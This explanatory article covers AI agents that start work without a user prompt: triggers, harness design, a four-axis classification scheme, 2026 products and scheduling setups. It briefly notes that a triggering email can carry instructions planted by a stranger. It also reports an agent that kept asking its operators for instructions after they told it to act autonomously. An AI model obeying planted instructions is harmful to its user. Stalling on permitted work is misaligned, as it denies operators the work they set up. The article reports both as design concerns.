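# Proactive and event-triggered AI agents that act without a user prompt

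## What starts an AI agent: requests, schedules, events and its own checks

An AI agent is a computer program that uses a language model to choose each step, such as reading a file, sending an email or changing a calendar entry, and ordinary software to carry it out. A language model is a program that has learned from very large amounts of text how to continue the text it receives. At first, agents mostly started work when a person typed a request. Since 2025, and especially in 2026, companies have released agents that also start work without one, and sell them as "proactive", "ambient" or "always-on" assistants.

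Suppose Marta has given such an assistant access to her email and her family's shared calendar. At 7:00 a.m. it sends her a summary of the day, because some weeks ago she asked for one every weekday. At 10:40 her daughter's school emails her that Thursday's concert will start at 4:00 p.m. instead of 6:00. The email starts the assistant, which reads the message, changes the calendar entry and drafts a reply for Marta to send. At 2:00 p.m. the assistant checks her email and calendar, as it does every few hours, without a particular task. It finds that her husband has just entered a dentist's appointment for 3:30 p.m. on Thursday, and it messages her about the clash. That evening she asks the assistant to move the appointment to Friday, and it does.

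Marta typed one message that day, but the assistant worked four times. Each stretch of work is called a run, which begins with a trigger and ends with the agent's last action. A user's request triggered the evening run, and a schedule triggered the morning summary. The school's email was an outside event, so the run it started was event-triggered. The two o'clock run was a periodic check, in which the agent starts at intervals and looks for something worth doing. In OpenClaw, an agent that became popular in early 2026, this is called a heartbeat. Periodic checks are easy to confuse with schedules because both depend on a clock, but a schedule starts a task that somebody has already described, whereas in a periodic check the agent has to look for one.

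The language model doesn't start any of these runs, because it computes only when another program sends it text. The software around the model, called the harness, supplies the model's tools, memory, permissions and triggers. When the school's email arrives, the harness puts together a text for the model: Marta's general instructions, notes from earlier runs, the email, and a list of available tools such as a calendar search. The model responds with the name of a tool and the input for it. The harness runs the tool, adds the result to the text and sends everything back to the model. This repeats until the model produces a closing message instead of another tool call, which ends the run.

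"Always-on" therefore describes the harness. According to The Next Web's *Gemini Spark, a 24/7 agentic assistant you can email like a colleague* (2026), Google's assistant Gemini Spark combines the model Gemini 3.5 with what Google calls the Antigravity harness. Spark runs on dedicated cloud machines, so it keeps running when the user closes the laptop.

All four triggers appear in 2026 products. Requests are still the usual trigger. At the launch of its assistant, Muse, Meta (2026) explained that people tell it what they need in its own app or in WhatsApp. OpenAI's release notes for ChatGPT Work, an agent introduced on 9 July 2026, list tasks that run once, repeat on a schedule or trigger, or monitor for changes. Gizmodo described a demonstration in which Spark responded to outside events. The agent listed who was coming to a block party and what each guest would bring, then updated the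 list whenever a new email about the party came in.

Periodic checks are harder to spot, because companies advertise the results and say little about the mechanism. In one example from OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, a television that the user bought a few weeks ago now costs $300 less. The agent (OpenAI calls its agents "dots") finds the lower price, looks up the store's price-match policy and, once the user approves, starts a refund request. Unless the store sends an advertisement with the new price, the agent has to check for it.

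Either an event or a schedule could start some tasks. Keverenge (2026), in *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide*, mentions a standing assignment to watch an internet bill, flag a price hike and look for a better deal. The bill's arrival by email could start that run, or a periodic check could find the bill a day later. The user would see much the same notification, but the trigger matters a good deal for security because a stranger can send an email and normally can't change the agent's schedule.

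### What a language model adds to timers and rules

Computers did work without a user prompt long before they ran language models. The Unix program cron has started programs at set times since the 1970s. Email filters sort messages into folders by sender. The web service IFTTT (short for "if this then that") links an event in one application to an action in another, and banks text customers when their balance drops below a chosen figure. AI agents mostly use this same kind of software as triggers, and what's new is what happens after the trigger fires.

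With a rule, somebody has to write down in advance both the condition to test and the action to take. Marta could have had a rule that deletes the matching calendar entry whenever an email from the school contains the word "cancelled". It would have missed the school's email about the concert, which did not contain that word, but an email saying that the bake sale was not cancelled after all would have made it delete the bake sale. Marta could add rules for "moved", "postponed" and "new time", but sooner or later the school would use wording she had not thought of. A language model can interpret the whole email and relate it to the calendar, however the school words it. The agent can then change the entry, draft a reply, ask Marta or do nothing, without anyone having specified in advance which action goes with which event.

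This openness makes an agent less predictable than a rule. A person can read a rule and know everything it will ever do, and it does the same thing every time. An agent can misread the email, pick an action its user would never have chosen, or follow an instruction that a stranger planted in the message. Each agent run also uses computing power, even when a periodic check finds nothing, while a rule runs at almost no expense. A rule is still the better tool for alerting someone when a bank balance falls below a fixed figure.

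In the Sequoia Capital talk *LIVE: Ambient Agents and the New Agent Inbox*, Harrison Chase, chief executive of LangChain, which makes software for building agents, also described several practical consequences of running agents without a prompt. A person chatting with agents can usually handle one at a time, or a few in separate windows, but events can start many runs at once, possibly thousands. Nobody is waiting for the answer, so a run can take longer, call many more tools and include steps for planning and for reviewing its own work. The user may also not know that a run is under way, so the agent needs somewhere to report. LangChain's prototype is an "agent inbox", a list of items that need a person's approval or answer.

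Chase sells tools for this kind of agent and offered no measurements in the talk. The points about numbers and waiting time hardly need any, since they follow from how the triggers work, but they don't establish whether the extra time produces better results. Chase gave the modest example of an email agent that had drafted replies and sent calendar invitations for about a year. Chase still used the inbox "all the time" to supervise it.

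### From "pro-activeness" to the products of 2026

*Intelligent Agents: Theory and Practice* (Michael Wooldridge and Nicholas Jennings, 1995), a survey that influenced how computer scientists use the word "agent", lists four properties of agents: autonomy, social ability, reactivity and pro-activeness. Reactivity means responding in good time to changes in the surroundings, and pro-activeness means taking the initiative in pursuit of a goal. By these definitions, an agent that files every incoming invoice as instructed is reactive, even if its user types very little. Of Marta's four runs, the two o'clock check comes closest to pro-activeness. Current marketing tends to call both kinds of behavior "proactive".

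Consumer software offered unprompted help soon afterwards, most famously through Microsoft's Office Assistant, the animated paperclip of Office 97. The present wave began in 2025, when Chase proposed the term "ambient agents" for agents that act on a stream of events. In September of that year, OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Pulse* (2025) announced a feature that used the user's chats, feedback and connected apps to research topics unprompted and deliver personalized updates. It only prepared material to read. At first, it was available only on phones and only to subscribers to the expensive Pro plan.

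OpenClaw, a free, open-source agent that people install on their own computers and talk to through messaging apps, went much further. It spread quickly among programmers in early 2026. In *Profoundly Proactive*, Siegler (2026), an investor and blogger, gives it part of the credit for what followed, but gives more to Instinct, a startup whose assistant messaged new users from the outset to tell them what it could do. Siegler thinks these messages matter because many people cannot think of anything to ask of an assistant that can do almost anything.

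The large companies followed within months. Google announced Spark on 19 May 2026 and offered it first to subscribers of AI Ultra, its top plan. *More people can now try Gemini Spark as Google broadens access* (Sharma, 2026) reported that Google opened it on 24 July to the cheaper AI Pro plan in the United States and to Ultra subscribers in most other countries, though not in the European Economic Area, the United Kingdom, Switzerland or Nigeria. Meta released Muse in the United States and Canada on 8 September and promised in *Introducing Muse* (2026) that it "proactively helps people meet their goals and suggests ideas". *Meta expands Muse to the U.K.* (Hutchinson, 2026) reported that it reached the United Kingdom in late November, and Meta's *Meet Muse* (2026) announced its arrival in the European Union on 7 December.

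OpenAI announced dots on 29 September 2026. *Meet OpenAI's "dots"* (Fried, 2026) explains that a user gives a dot a goal and sets limits on what it may do alone, and that the dot then works in the background on its own cloud computer and sends a message when it needs attention or more detail. At launch, each user could have one dot, and dots were available on OpenAI's Pro, Business and Enterprise plans, so an individual needed Pro, at $100 a month or more. In November, OpenAI tested dots with selected subscribers to the $20 Plus plan. On 2 December, it opened them to all Plus subscribers, turned them on by default for Enterprise customers, and extended them to the European Economic Area, the United Kingdom and Switzerland.

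Cost had a good deal to do with the slow start. An OpenAI executive had called dots "compute-heavy" in early November. *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI then began to route many tasks to models cheaper than GPT-6 Astra, on which dots had launched. In OpenAI's own test, one of the newer models, GPT-6.2 Sol, costs about a seventh as much as GPT-6 Astra on the harder everyday tasks. A price cut matters more for agents of this kind than for chatbots, because schedules, events and periodic checks can keep adding to an agent's costs while its users sleep, when a chatbot costs its maker little.

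### How many people use them

Meta has given the most detailed figures. Mark Zuckerberg told investors on 21 October that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up a Muse agent since 8 September and that a quarter of them used it daily (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse*). Shopping was the most common use, with an average purchase of more than $200. The Information's *Meta's Muse Tops 3 Million Weekly Users* gives more modest figures from internal data. Within weeks of the launch, more than 3 million people gave Muse at least one prompt a week, and more than 4 million used it in some way. If both sets of figures describe roughly the same weeks, fewer than half of the people who set up an agent used it in a given week.

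The gap between 3 and 4 million suggests that perhaps a million people a week used Muse without asking it for anything. They may have read its suggestions or let it carry on with earlier assignments. The figures do not separate these two uses or count the runs that began without a request. They also all come from Meta, although Siegler noted in late October that Muse was at the top of Apple's App Store six weeks after launch, which is some outside evidence of demand. Forlini's account of OpenAI's December briefing contains no user count for dots.

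Anyone deciding whether to use, build or supervise an agent that acts without a user prompt needs to know how it differs from other agents. The labels make this unclear. *The 5 biggest announcements from OpenAI's blockbuster AI conference* (Scribner, 2026) calls dots "always-on", Chase says "ambient" and OpenAI says "proactive". Each word combines four things: what starts the agent, who picks the task, how much the agent does without approval, and how long it works.

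In *Dots opens up*, Ortiz (2026) describes setting up a dot and typing nothing further. Ortiz, a reporter who had rarely found a helpful use for an agent, was surprised to start receiving very good notifications. Siegler was similarly impressed, but expects people to switch off an assistant that speaks up too often or whose suggestions reveal how much it knows about them. These are the impressions of two early users who write about technology for a living, and they do not settle how often unprompted help is worth having.

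The people responsible for an agent must act differently when nobody is present at the start of a run. A person who types a request is there when the work begins and will probably look at the result, but an email can start a run at three in the morning with nobody watching. OpenAI's December update gave dots an activity view in which users can monitor, stop or redirect background work, but a user who is asleep will not have it open.

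## Classifying an agent by start, initiative, autonomy and task length

An agent that reads a calendar at three in the morning and an agent that moves money at three in the morning both count as "always-on". Four questions about a run tell them apart:

1. What started this run?
2. Who chose the task?
3. What could the agent do without approval?
4. How long did the run last?

The answers give the run's start, initiative, autonomy and task length. They apply to a single run because a product's answers can change within a day, as they did for Marta's assistant. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documented 30 widely used agents and rated their autonomy on a five-level scale. Within one product, it put ordinary chat at Level 1 and "deep research", in which the agent searches and reads for a long time before it answers, at Levels 3 to 5. Classifying a whole product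 means listing the kinds of run it performs and answering the questions for each kind.

### Where to draw the lines

Two people will classify a run alike only if they settle the awkward cases in the same way, and every axis has some.

The start of a run is whatever made the harness call the model at that moment. If the user sent the agent a message, by any channel, the start is a request. An email from Marta to her assistant is a request, while the school's email to Marta is an event. When a timer starts the run, the start is a schedule if the harness sends the model a named task, and a periodic check if the harness just tells it to see whether anything needs doing. If software looks for new mail every few minutes but calls the model only when it finds some, the run is event-triggered, because it would not have happened without the email.

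Anthropic's *Building always-on agents* (2026), a guide for programmers, uses "event" more broadly to mean anything that can wake an agent, including scheduled tasks. This definition suits a programmer building one inbox for all triggers, but a classification has to separate schedules from outside events.

An agent's initiative depends on how much of the task a person specified before the run. Initiative is lowest when the person named the task itself, such as a summary of the day. It is higher when the person named only a goal, such as keeping the family calendar in order, and left the agent to find tasks that serve it. It is highest when nobody had mentioned the matter.

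Every agent chooses some of its own steps, so classifying an agent also requires a rule for telling a step from a new task. *Asking for What Was Never Requested* (Levy, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) describes a customer who wants the boots in a pending order changed to size 8. The customer gives a name and ZIP code but has neither the order number nor the email address on the account. One agent asked for those two details sixteen times and never changed the boots. Another used the name and ZIP code to find the account, then found the order and size-8 boots in the same material. The paper calls the second agent proactive because the customer requested none of those lookups, and it treats what an agent pursues as a separate axis.

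The lookups did not give the agent a new task, though, because the customer's request would have failed without them. This suggests a workable rule that extra work is a step if the request would have failed without it, and otherwise a further task the agent chose. The agent would have taken the initiative if it had also offered the customer a waterproofing spray.

Some evidence suggests that people can apply distinctions like this consistently. Levy and colleagues asked two raters whether questions that an agent might pursue reached a need that the request had not stated, and the raters agreed on 88% of the questions. They agreed on only 68% of pairs when asked which of two questions was the better move. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.76 for the first judgement and 0.24 for the second. Two raters are very few, but the gap is wide. It seems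 much easier to agree on whether an agent went beyond its request than on whether it chose well, so a classification should record only the former.

Autonomy is the most serious action the agent could have taken during the run without a person's approval. An agent that had permission to send email but only read it is classed with agents that can send it. Permission the user gave in advance does not count as approval, because nobody reviews the specific action before it happens.

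*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without user involvement, and treats the reach of its tools separately, as "agency". In the paper's example, an agent with only a calculator runs unsupervised in the background all day, so it has high autonomy and low agency. It would rank near the bottom if agents were classified by what they could do without approval, because the worst it could do is miscalculate. The paper's definition is better for studying how people and agents divide up work. However, people who ask about autonomy mostly want to know what could go wrong, and for that purpose the classification has to include the reach of the tools.

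Task length is commonly measured as either clock time or the time a skilled person would need. An agent may do in ten minutes what takes a programmer a day, so anyone who gives a figure should state which measure it uses. Clock time should exclude waits for a person and gaps between runs. Otherwise, a two-minute job that needs approval at midnight would count as an eight-hour run if nobody approved it until morning. Anthropic points out that an always-on agent is idle most of the time, and some of its runs may last only seconds.

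*Agentic Coding Needs Proactivity, Not Just Autonomy* (Bui and Evangelopoulos, 2026) argues that "long-horizon" should describe work in which evidence arrives over time and the right action changes with it, not simply work with many steps. In its example, a payment company announces that it will retire an old version of its software interface in two weeks. The coding agent should at first stay silent, because only a release note mentions the change and the developer is busy with an unrelated incident. It should speak up later, when the developer starts to edit the checkout code, the automated tests begin to show warnings and the team agrees to switch that week. The assignment lasts two weeks, though no single run need last longer than a minute, so both lengths are worth recording.

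### Cases in which the axes come apart

The table below applies the four questions to some common kinds of run. The permissions are the usual settings, which a user or company could change, and the lengths are rough elapsed times.

| Run | What started it | Who chose the task | What the agent could do without approval | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduled report with a fixed template | Schedule | A person, in every detail | Send one message to a fixed address | Seconds to minutes |
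| Agent that fixes software bugs | Event (a failed test) | A person chose the kind of task; the failed test supplied the case | Edit a copy of the code and propose the change | Minutes to hours |
| Day-long research run | User's request | The user | Search, read and write a report | About a day |
| Unrequested suggestion in a code editor | Event (a pause in the user's typing) | The agent | Display text | About a second |
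| Chatbot that volunteers a warning | User's request | The user chose the question; the agent added the warning | Display text | Seconds |
| Always-on assistant looking for ways to help | Periodic check | The agent | Read the connected apps | Minutes |
| Always-on assistant answering a message | User's request | The user | Whatever the user's settings allow | Seconds to hours |
| Browser agent that fills in a booking form | User's request | The user | Click, type and submit on outside websites | Minutes |

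An agent can have a lot of initiative and little autonomy, or the reverse. The editor's suggestion appears without a request, but it changes nothing until the programmer accepts it. Feng and colleagues put code completions of this kind at the lowest of their levels of autonomy. The browser agent does exactly the task its user gave it, but may complete the whole task alone.

Tasks that start on a timer vary widely in how much the model decides. *SemaClaw* (2026) describes a personal-agent harness that has four kinds of scheduled task. The simplest sends a prewritten message without calling a language model, so it isn't an agent run. The second runs a plain script. The third uses a script for the predictable part of the work and leaves the rest to the model. This mixture would suit most reports with a fixed template. The fourth starts a full agent that plans and carries out many steps.

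Suppose someone asks a chatbot how much bleach to add to a bucket that already holds an ammonia cleaner, and the chatbot also warns that the two give off a poisonous gas. Researchers disagree about whether this unrequested warning is proactive. *(Computer) Vision in Action* (2026), a study of voice agents, counts both starting a conversation and taking any initiative during one as proactivity. Others use the word only for agents that speak first. Classifying start and initiative separately resolves the disagreement, because the user started the run and the agent chose to add the warning.

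The always-on assistant needs more than one row. *OpenAI Dots Run Read-Only Research When Nobody Is Asking* (Southern, 2026) reports that OpenAI's dots can review a user's connected apps between conversations, but only with tools that read. *Who OpenAI's always-on agents work for* (Reynar, 2026) quotes another example from OpenAI, in which an early tester's dot noticed that he had forgotten to invoice a publication, prepared the invoice, and sent it once he approved. That dot took a great deal of initiative but had little authority. Dots also start investigating as soon as a bug report appears in OpenAI's own Slack channels. That run is event-triggered, and the task is of a kind that the company wants done every time.

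An agent can start without a prompt and still show no initiative, because a timer only gives it the chance to act. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes OpenClaw agents that had periodic checks and scheduled jobs but very rarely used them to act on their own, and instead asked their operators for detailed instructions. One agent, Ash, did this even though its operators had told it to act autonomously. Faulty software may explain some of this, since the timers often failed to fire, and newer models may behave differently.

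### What published schemes measure

Researchers have proposed several scales for agents, and these measure different things. Besides those of Feng and colleagues and of Bui and Evangelopoulos, two are especially relevant. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) describe four dimensions of agency in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, and Oh, Do and colleagues (2026) offer five dimensions for designing proactive assistants in *Foundations of Proactive Agents*. None of these schemes fully covers all four axes used here (start, initiative, autonomy and task length).

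| Scheme | Start | Initiative | Autonomy | Task length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues | Absent | Not graded | Five levels | Mentioned at Level 3 |
| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel | Absent | Only in the top grade of goal complexity | Six levels | A stand-in for goal complexity |
| Bui and Evangelopoulos | Part of each level | Whether and when to act | Defined, not graded | Redefined as evidence that arrives over time |
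| Oh and colleagues | User, event or agent | Taken for granted | Prepare, suggest or execute | Absent |

Feng and colleagues name their levels after the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. They sketch how one agent would work at different levels on a request for help understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States. At Level 1, the user plans the work and the agent offers search terms and summaries. At Level 2, the user and agent draw up a plan together and split the tasks. At Level 3, the agent plans and does the research, and consults the user about its direction. The model, tools and request stay the same throughout, which makes a strong case that autonomy is a design choice and does not simply rise with ability.

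The scheme's reliance on a single request also limits it. Feng and colleagues define a "user" as the person or AI system that issues the initial request. When a failed test starts a run at night, nobody quite fits that definition. One could name the employee who set up the trigger, but that employee may have since left the company.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel adapt their autonomy scale from the one engineers use for self-driving cars. Their other dimensions are efficacy, goal complexity and generality. Efficacy combines the size of an agent's effects with where they occur: in a simulation, in the world through human intermediaries, or directly in the physical world. An agent that can only observe scores zero in all three settings. A scale based only on the user's role misses that an agent can read for hours without supervision and still be unable to change anything.

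Initiative is harder to place in the scheme. Only the highest grade of goal complexity includes agents that generate their own goals, and an agent in that grade must also manage everything in the grades below. A code editor that guesses the next line has set itself a task, but a tiny one, so it has no natural place on the scale. Task length, based on how long people need for comparable tasks, serves as a rough measure of complexity.

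Bui and Evangelopoulos come closest to distinguishing initiative from autonomy. They define autonomy as the ability to act without supervision, and proactivity as deciding whether and when to act without an explicit prompt. At their first level, Reactive, agents run only when a developer starts them. Scheduled agents run at set times or after predefined events. Situation-Aware agents monitor events continuously, judge whether speaking is worth interrupting the developer, and learn from how the developer responds.

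The paper rated five coding products from public documents. It rated Cursor's Background Agents as Reactive, and GitHub Copilot's coding agent, Google's Jules, Cursor Automations and Anthropic's Claude Code Routines as Scheduled. Only a LangChain reference design qualified as Situation-Aware, and it was a concept, not a product in use. Companies don't document everything they build, so the ratings may be too low. Another drawback is that the top level requires several things at once. Marta's two o'clock check found a clash that nobody had asked about, but if her assistant never learns from her reactions, that run is rated Scheduled, the same as a report that has used one template for years.

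Only Oh and colleagues treat the start as a separate dimension. In their scheme, the search for useful work can begin with an ongoing user request, an outside event or the agent's own review. The chatbot's warning therefore counts as proactive help triggered by a user's request. Two timing dimensions cover how soon the user will need the help and whether the agent works while the user is active or during a quiet period. Another dimension, task scope, separates help with the current task from help with a different one. The last, intervention depth, is whether the agent prepares material, suggests a step or executes it.

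Proactivity in this scheme means anticipating needs without an explicit request, which excludes both the scheduled report and the day-long research run. That definition is reasonable for designing proactive assistants, but it gives designers no way to compare them with other agents. In the researchers' own experiments, skill at the task correlated only weakly (0.34) with choosing the depth that the user preferred, which gives some support for keeping the dimensions separate.

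Some schemes merge how an agent starts with how much autonomy it has, which produces odd results. *A Design Space for Intelligent Agents in Mixed-Initiative Visual Analytics* (2025) defines autonomy by whether an agent can decide and act without an outside stimulus. A bug-fixing agent with permission to change a company's live software would therefore lack autonomy in one important sense if a failed test triggered it. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a collection of definitions, includes a scale that rates an AI's role but adds a condition about the start at its second level, where the AI has a substantive role "but only when invoked by a human". *Agentic AI in Healthcare & Medicine* (2026) avoids the problem by rating event-triggered activation and human control during execution separately. A hospital might want an agent that reacts to abnormal vital signs at once but asks before it changes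 a patient's chart.

### Is an unprompted run only a delayed prompt?

A skeptic could reply that no run is truly unprompted, because somebody had already installed the agent, connected the email account and written instructions that serve as the prompt. Some products fit this description well. Anthropic's *Introducing routines in Claude Code* (2026) presents automations for which a user writes a prompt once. The prompt stays readable in the settings, and the coding agent runs it on a schedule, after a call from another program or in response to an event.

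The skeptic is largely right about schedules. Marta would get much the same summary if she typed the same words at seven every morning. The main difference is that a person typing a request knows what has changed since yesterday. Marta would not ask for a summary of her working day while on vacation, but the agent will keep producing one under her standing instruction.

Events fit the description of a delayed prompt less well, because part of what the model receives did not exist when the user wrote the instruction. "Fix any failing test" authorizes work on bugs that don't exist yet. When the concert moved, Marta had already given the general instruction, but the school supplied the details that determined what the assistant did.

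The objection fails for periodic checks. The tester with the forgotten invoice had never asked his dot for an invoice. If connecting his apps counted as a prompt, it would also count as the prompt for everything else the dot might do with them, and "prompt" would no longer distinguish one run from another.

The person or company that set up the trigger is responsible for a run, even if nobody prompts the agent when it starts. But their earlier instruction can fix the task completely or hardly at all, so how a run starts doesn't determine who chose its task. The same task can also start in different ways. Anthropic's documentation for routines gives the example of a single task, reviewing proposed code changes, that runs every night, whenever a deployment script calls it, and whenever somebody proposes a new change.

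### Do the axes move together in practice?

Another objection is that one scale is enough for real products, even though the axes differ in principle. On this view, the agents that start without a user will also be the ones that act without approval, because nobody is awake to approve a step at three in the morning.

Anthropic says its routines show no approval prompts during a run. The user limits a routine beforehand by choosing which code repositories, network connections and outside services it can reach.

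Staufer and colleagues found a similar pattern in enterprise agents, which businesses use to automate work such as sales and customer support. People set up the triggers, actions and limits by hand, sometimes with AI assistance at Levels 1 to 2. Once in use, the agents often operate at Levels 3 to 5. An event such as a new email or a database change starts them, and they carry out the task without human involvement. Staufer and colleagues report this pattern for six of the 30 agents they surveyed: Glean, Google Gemini Enterprise, IBM watsonx, Microsoft Copilot Studio, n8n and OpenAI AgentKit. In a separate case study, HubSpot's Breeze agents reached Level 5 when events or data changes triggered them. Breeze requires approval for actions by default, but agents that start automatically can work in the background without it.

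This latest edition of the Index is useful but limited evidence for the objection. It relies on public information up to the end of 2025 and includes no tests of how the agents behave. It also covers only agents with at least Level 2 autonomy and the ability to make changes on a computer. That rule excludes an agent that starts when an email arrives and only notifies somebody, so the survey cannot show how common such agents are. The rating of Levels 3 to 5 is also a little puzzling, since an agent at Level 3 is supposed to consult its user.

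Perplexity's Comet, an agent in the same survey that operates a web browser, is a counterexample. It starts when a user types a request, yet it works at Levels 4 to 5, the highest in the Index. Staufer and colleagues found no way for the user to take part between Comet's start and finish. By contrast, Dots doing read-only research start unprompted but have very little authority.

Contrary to the objection, approval also doesn't have to come during the night. An agent can prepare the work, then stop and wait, as the dot did with the invoice. Waiting rules out only the actions that lose their value by morning. Many enterprise agents do combine an event-triggered start with high autonomy, but that is because somebody chose those settings.

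### What each axis predicts

Who can start an agent, and how often, depends on what triggers it. A stranger could start Marta's assistant fifty times in an afternoon if every email triggers it, but not at all if it runs only at her request, however much authority the assistant has.

An agent's initiative predicts how often it will do competent work that nobody wanted. Marta asked for the morning summary, though it may contain mistakes. But a message about a clash that she and her husband already sorted out over breakfast can be a false alarm even if it is accurate. A list of permissions would not reveal this risk, because even a code editor that is only allowed to display text carries it.

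Autonomy mainly determines how much damage a mistake can do before a person sees it. Suppose the assistant misreads the new time of the concert. If it can only suggest a change, Marta sees a wrong suggestion. If it can edit the shared calendar, her husband may leave work at the wrong time. Too much autonomy can also reduce trust, even without a mistake. Participants in the study by Oh and colleagues reported less trust in an agent that did its work correctly but skipped a required approval.

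The longer the task, the more work an agent can base on an early error. An agent that misunderstands the question at the start of a day-long research run may spend the whole day reading the wrong material, whereas a programmer can dismiss a bad code suggestion at a glance. Long runs also leave reviewers with more to check, even when the user started the run, chose the task and approved every step that needed approval.

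## Setting up triggers and deciding whose messages can start a run

Setting up a trigger means deciding when the harness calls the model and what text it sends. Most of this is ordinary programming, with ordinary failures. For example, a run scheduled for 7:00 a.m. may not start if the computer is asleep. The unusual difficulty is that an email that starts a run can also contain instructions for the model.

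Three systems have detailed public documentation: OpenClaw, GitHub Agentic Workflows, and the routines in Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code. GitHub is a website where programmers keep code in "repositories", report bugs as "issues" and propose changes as "pull requests". GitHub (2026) opened Agentic Workflows for public preview on 11 June 2026. Anthropic now calls routines "scheduled tasks", but the old name is clearer because an event can also start one.

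### One email, from arrival to record

When the school's email about Thursday's concert reaches Marta's inbox, the email service sends a notification to a web address that the harness provides. Programmers call this a webhook. If a service doesn't offer webhooks, the harness has to check for new mail every minute or so.

The harness first applies a filter, which is ordinary code that tests fixed conditions. Marta's filter might let through only mail from the school, her relatives and the dentist. In Claude Code, the owner of a routine can filter pull requests by title, label, branch and other fields, for instance to skip drafts or to start a run only when somebody adds a certain label. Filtering takes very little compute, and every message it rejects saves a model call. But it will also reject an important message if the school starts writing from a new address.

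Next, the harness checks whether it has already handled this email. Services sometimes send the same notification twice, so the harness keeps a list of message identifiers and drops repeats. OpenClaw's *Automation schedules* advises programmers to save such records rather than rely on the model's memory.

The harness then assembles the text for the model, and a good one marks which part is Marta's standing instruction and which is the email. When a trigger fires in Claude Code, the model receives the saved prompt as its assignment. The prompt does not count as a live message from the user, so it can't serve as consent to any action later in the run. Each repository event also starts a new session. If a programmer updates a pull request twice, two runs start, and neither has the other's notes.

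The model reads the text, looks up Thursday in the calendar and chooses among doing nothing, notifying Marta, asking her, and acting. Here it acts on the calendar and asks her about the reply, which it leaves as a draft. For an email about a lost scarf, doing nothing would probably be right. The choice depends on how bad each mistake would be, but the harness must be able to carry out all four options. Doing nothing needs special handling because a model always produces some text. OpenClaw and Hermes, an agent made by Nous Research, both reserve a fixed reply that makes the harness send nothing. Nous Research's *cron troubleshooting* warns owners to check that their prompt isn't accidentally suppressing every result.

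Finally, the harness records the email's identifier, the calendar change and the draft waiting for Marta. Without a record of the draft, the two o'clock check might write it again. OpenClaw keeps separate records of whether a job ran, whether its result reached the recipient and whether the whole request was complete. This helps because a run can end normally without completing its task. In Claude Code, "Succeeded" means only that the session ended without a reported failure, so an owner has to open the transcript to see whether, for example, a blocked network request stopped the work.

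### The same steps for a schedule

A clock starts the morning summary, so the harness has no sender to check. The schedule alone determines when the summary runs, and people often get schedules wrong. Programmers usually write them as cron expressions, which have five fields for minute, hour, day of the month, month and day of the week. Claude Code reads the hours in a plain cron expression as Coordinated Universal Time, so a "9:00" summary reaches a New Yorker at 4:00 or 5:00 in the morning. In another example, from OpenClaw's documentation, an owner wants a job to run at 9:00 on the 15th of the month, but only if the 15th is a Monday. The obvious expression runs it on every 15th and every Monday, which makes five or six runs a month instead of at most one.

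To avoid duplicates, the harness identifies each run by the time it was due, such as Tuesday's 7:00 summary. The model receives the task Marta described and fetches the day's appointments and mail. It has less to decide than with the school's email, because Marta expects a summary every weekday and would think something had broken if none came. The record has to include when the summary last ran so that the next one covers only what is new.

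OpenClaw's *How automations work* describes a sensible way to set up schedules. When a user has asked for much the same job several times, the agent offers to schedule it. It restates the time, time zone and task in a plain sentence, and the user confirms that sentence instead of a cron expression. The agent then creates the job and runs it immediately, so the user sees real output before the scheduled runs begin. If this test fails, the agent removes the job. These steps would probably expose both of the timetable errors above.

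### The same steps for a periodic check

OpenClaw's *Heartbeat migration* explains that periodic checks now run as ordinary scheduled jobs instead of through a separate heartbeat mechanism. A new installation includes one called "Proactive check". By default, it runs every 30 minutes, waits until the agent is idle, and sends the owner a direct message with anything worth reporting. The owner can restrict it to certain hours.

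The owner usually gives a check a list of things to look at, because it has no email or named task to work from. digitalknk's *HEARTBEAT.md Example*, written by an OpenClaw user for the older format, has the agent look every half hour for urgent messages from approved senders, every hour for stalled tasks, and every two hours for meetings that need preparation. It ends with general rules, including one against repeating old alerts.

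That rule matters because a check can't recognize duplicates by message identifier. A check that finds the clash between the dentist and the concert at 2:00 will find it again at 2:30, and an agent without notes would report it every half hour until somebody moved the appointment. The old heartbeat suppressed some repeats automatically, but the new jobs don't, and OpenClaw warns owners who upgrade that repeated updates can now reach them. Each job has a private notepad, which the agent can read and update during a run. A useful entry would be "told Marta about Thursday's clash at 2:00, no answer yet".

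Owners can also use a script to decide when to call the model. OpenClaw will run one as often as every 30 seconds and call the model only if the script reports something new, such as a change in the result of a software test. This makes the run event-triggered and saves a lot of money, but the script has the limits of any fixed rule. The two work well together if the script checks for any change to the calendar and the model judges whether the change matters.

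The table shows the main settings in the three systems, according to OpenClaw, GitHub, Anthropic and a guide to GitHub's workflows on the documentation site Mintlify.

| | OpenClaw | GitHub Agentic Workflows | Claude Code routines |
|---|---|---|---|
| What can start a run | A set time, an interval, the end of a command, or output from a running program | A schedule, a repository event, a typed command or a manual start | A schedule (hourly at most), a call from another program, a repository event or a manual start |
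| How the owner narrows it | Active hours, idle time only, a script that tests a condition | Type of event, who may use a command, trust level of the content | Conditions on pull requests |
| What the owner can limit | The tools a job may use and how long it may run | Permissions, network access and the kinds of output | Repositories, network access and connected services |

GitHub's workflows have read-only permission by default, whereas a new Claude Code routine includes every outside service its owner has connected. The agent can write to those services as well as read them, so the owner has to remove the ones the task doesn't need.

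### What a check every 30 minutes adds up to

An agent that checks for work every 30 minutes runs 48 times a day, or 1,440 times in a 30-day month. This example assumes that each run uses 20,000 tokens, the word fragments that models process and companies charge for, and that 1% of runs end in a wrong action. The token figure is reasonable because the harness resends the whole text after every tool call, so a run that starts with 5,000 tokens and makes three tool calls uses at least 20,000.

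| Setup | Runs a day | Tokens a day | Wrong actions in 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day and night | 48 | 960,000 | 14.4 |
| 8 a.m. to 10 p.m. only | 28 | 560,000 | 8.4 |
| A script lets six checks a day through | 6 | 120,000 | 1.8, if the rate stays at 1% |

Most of the 960,000 tokens in the first row would go on finding out that nothing had changed.

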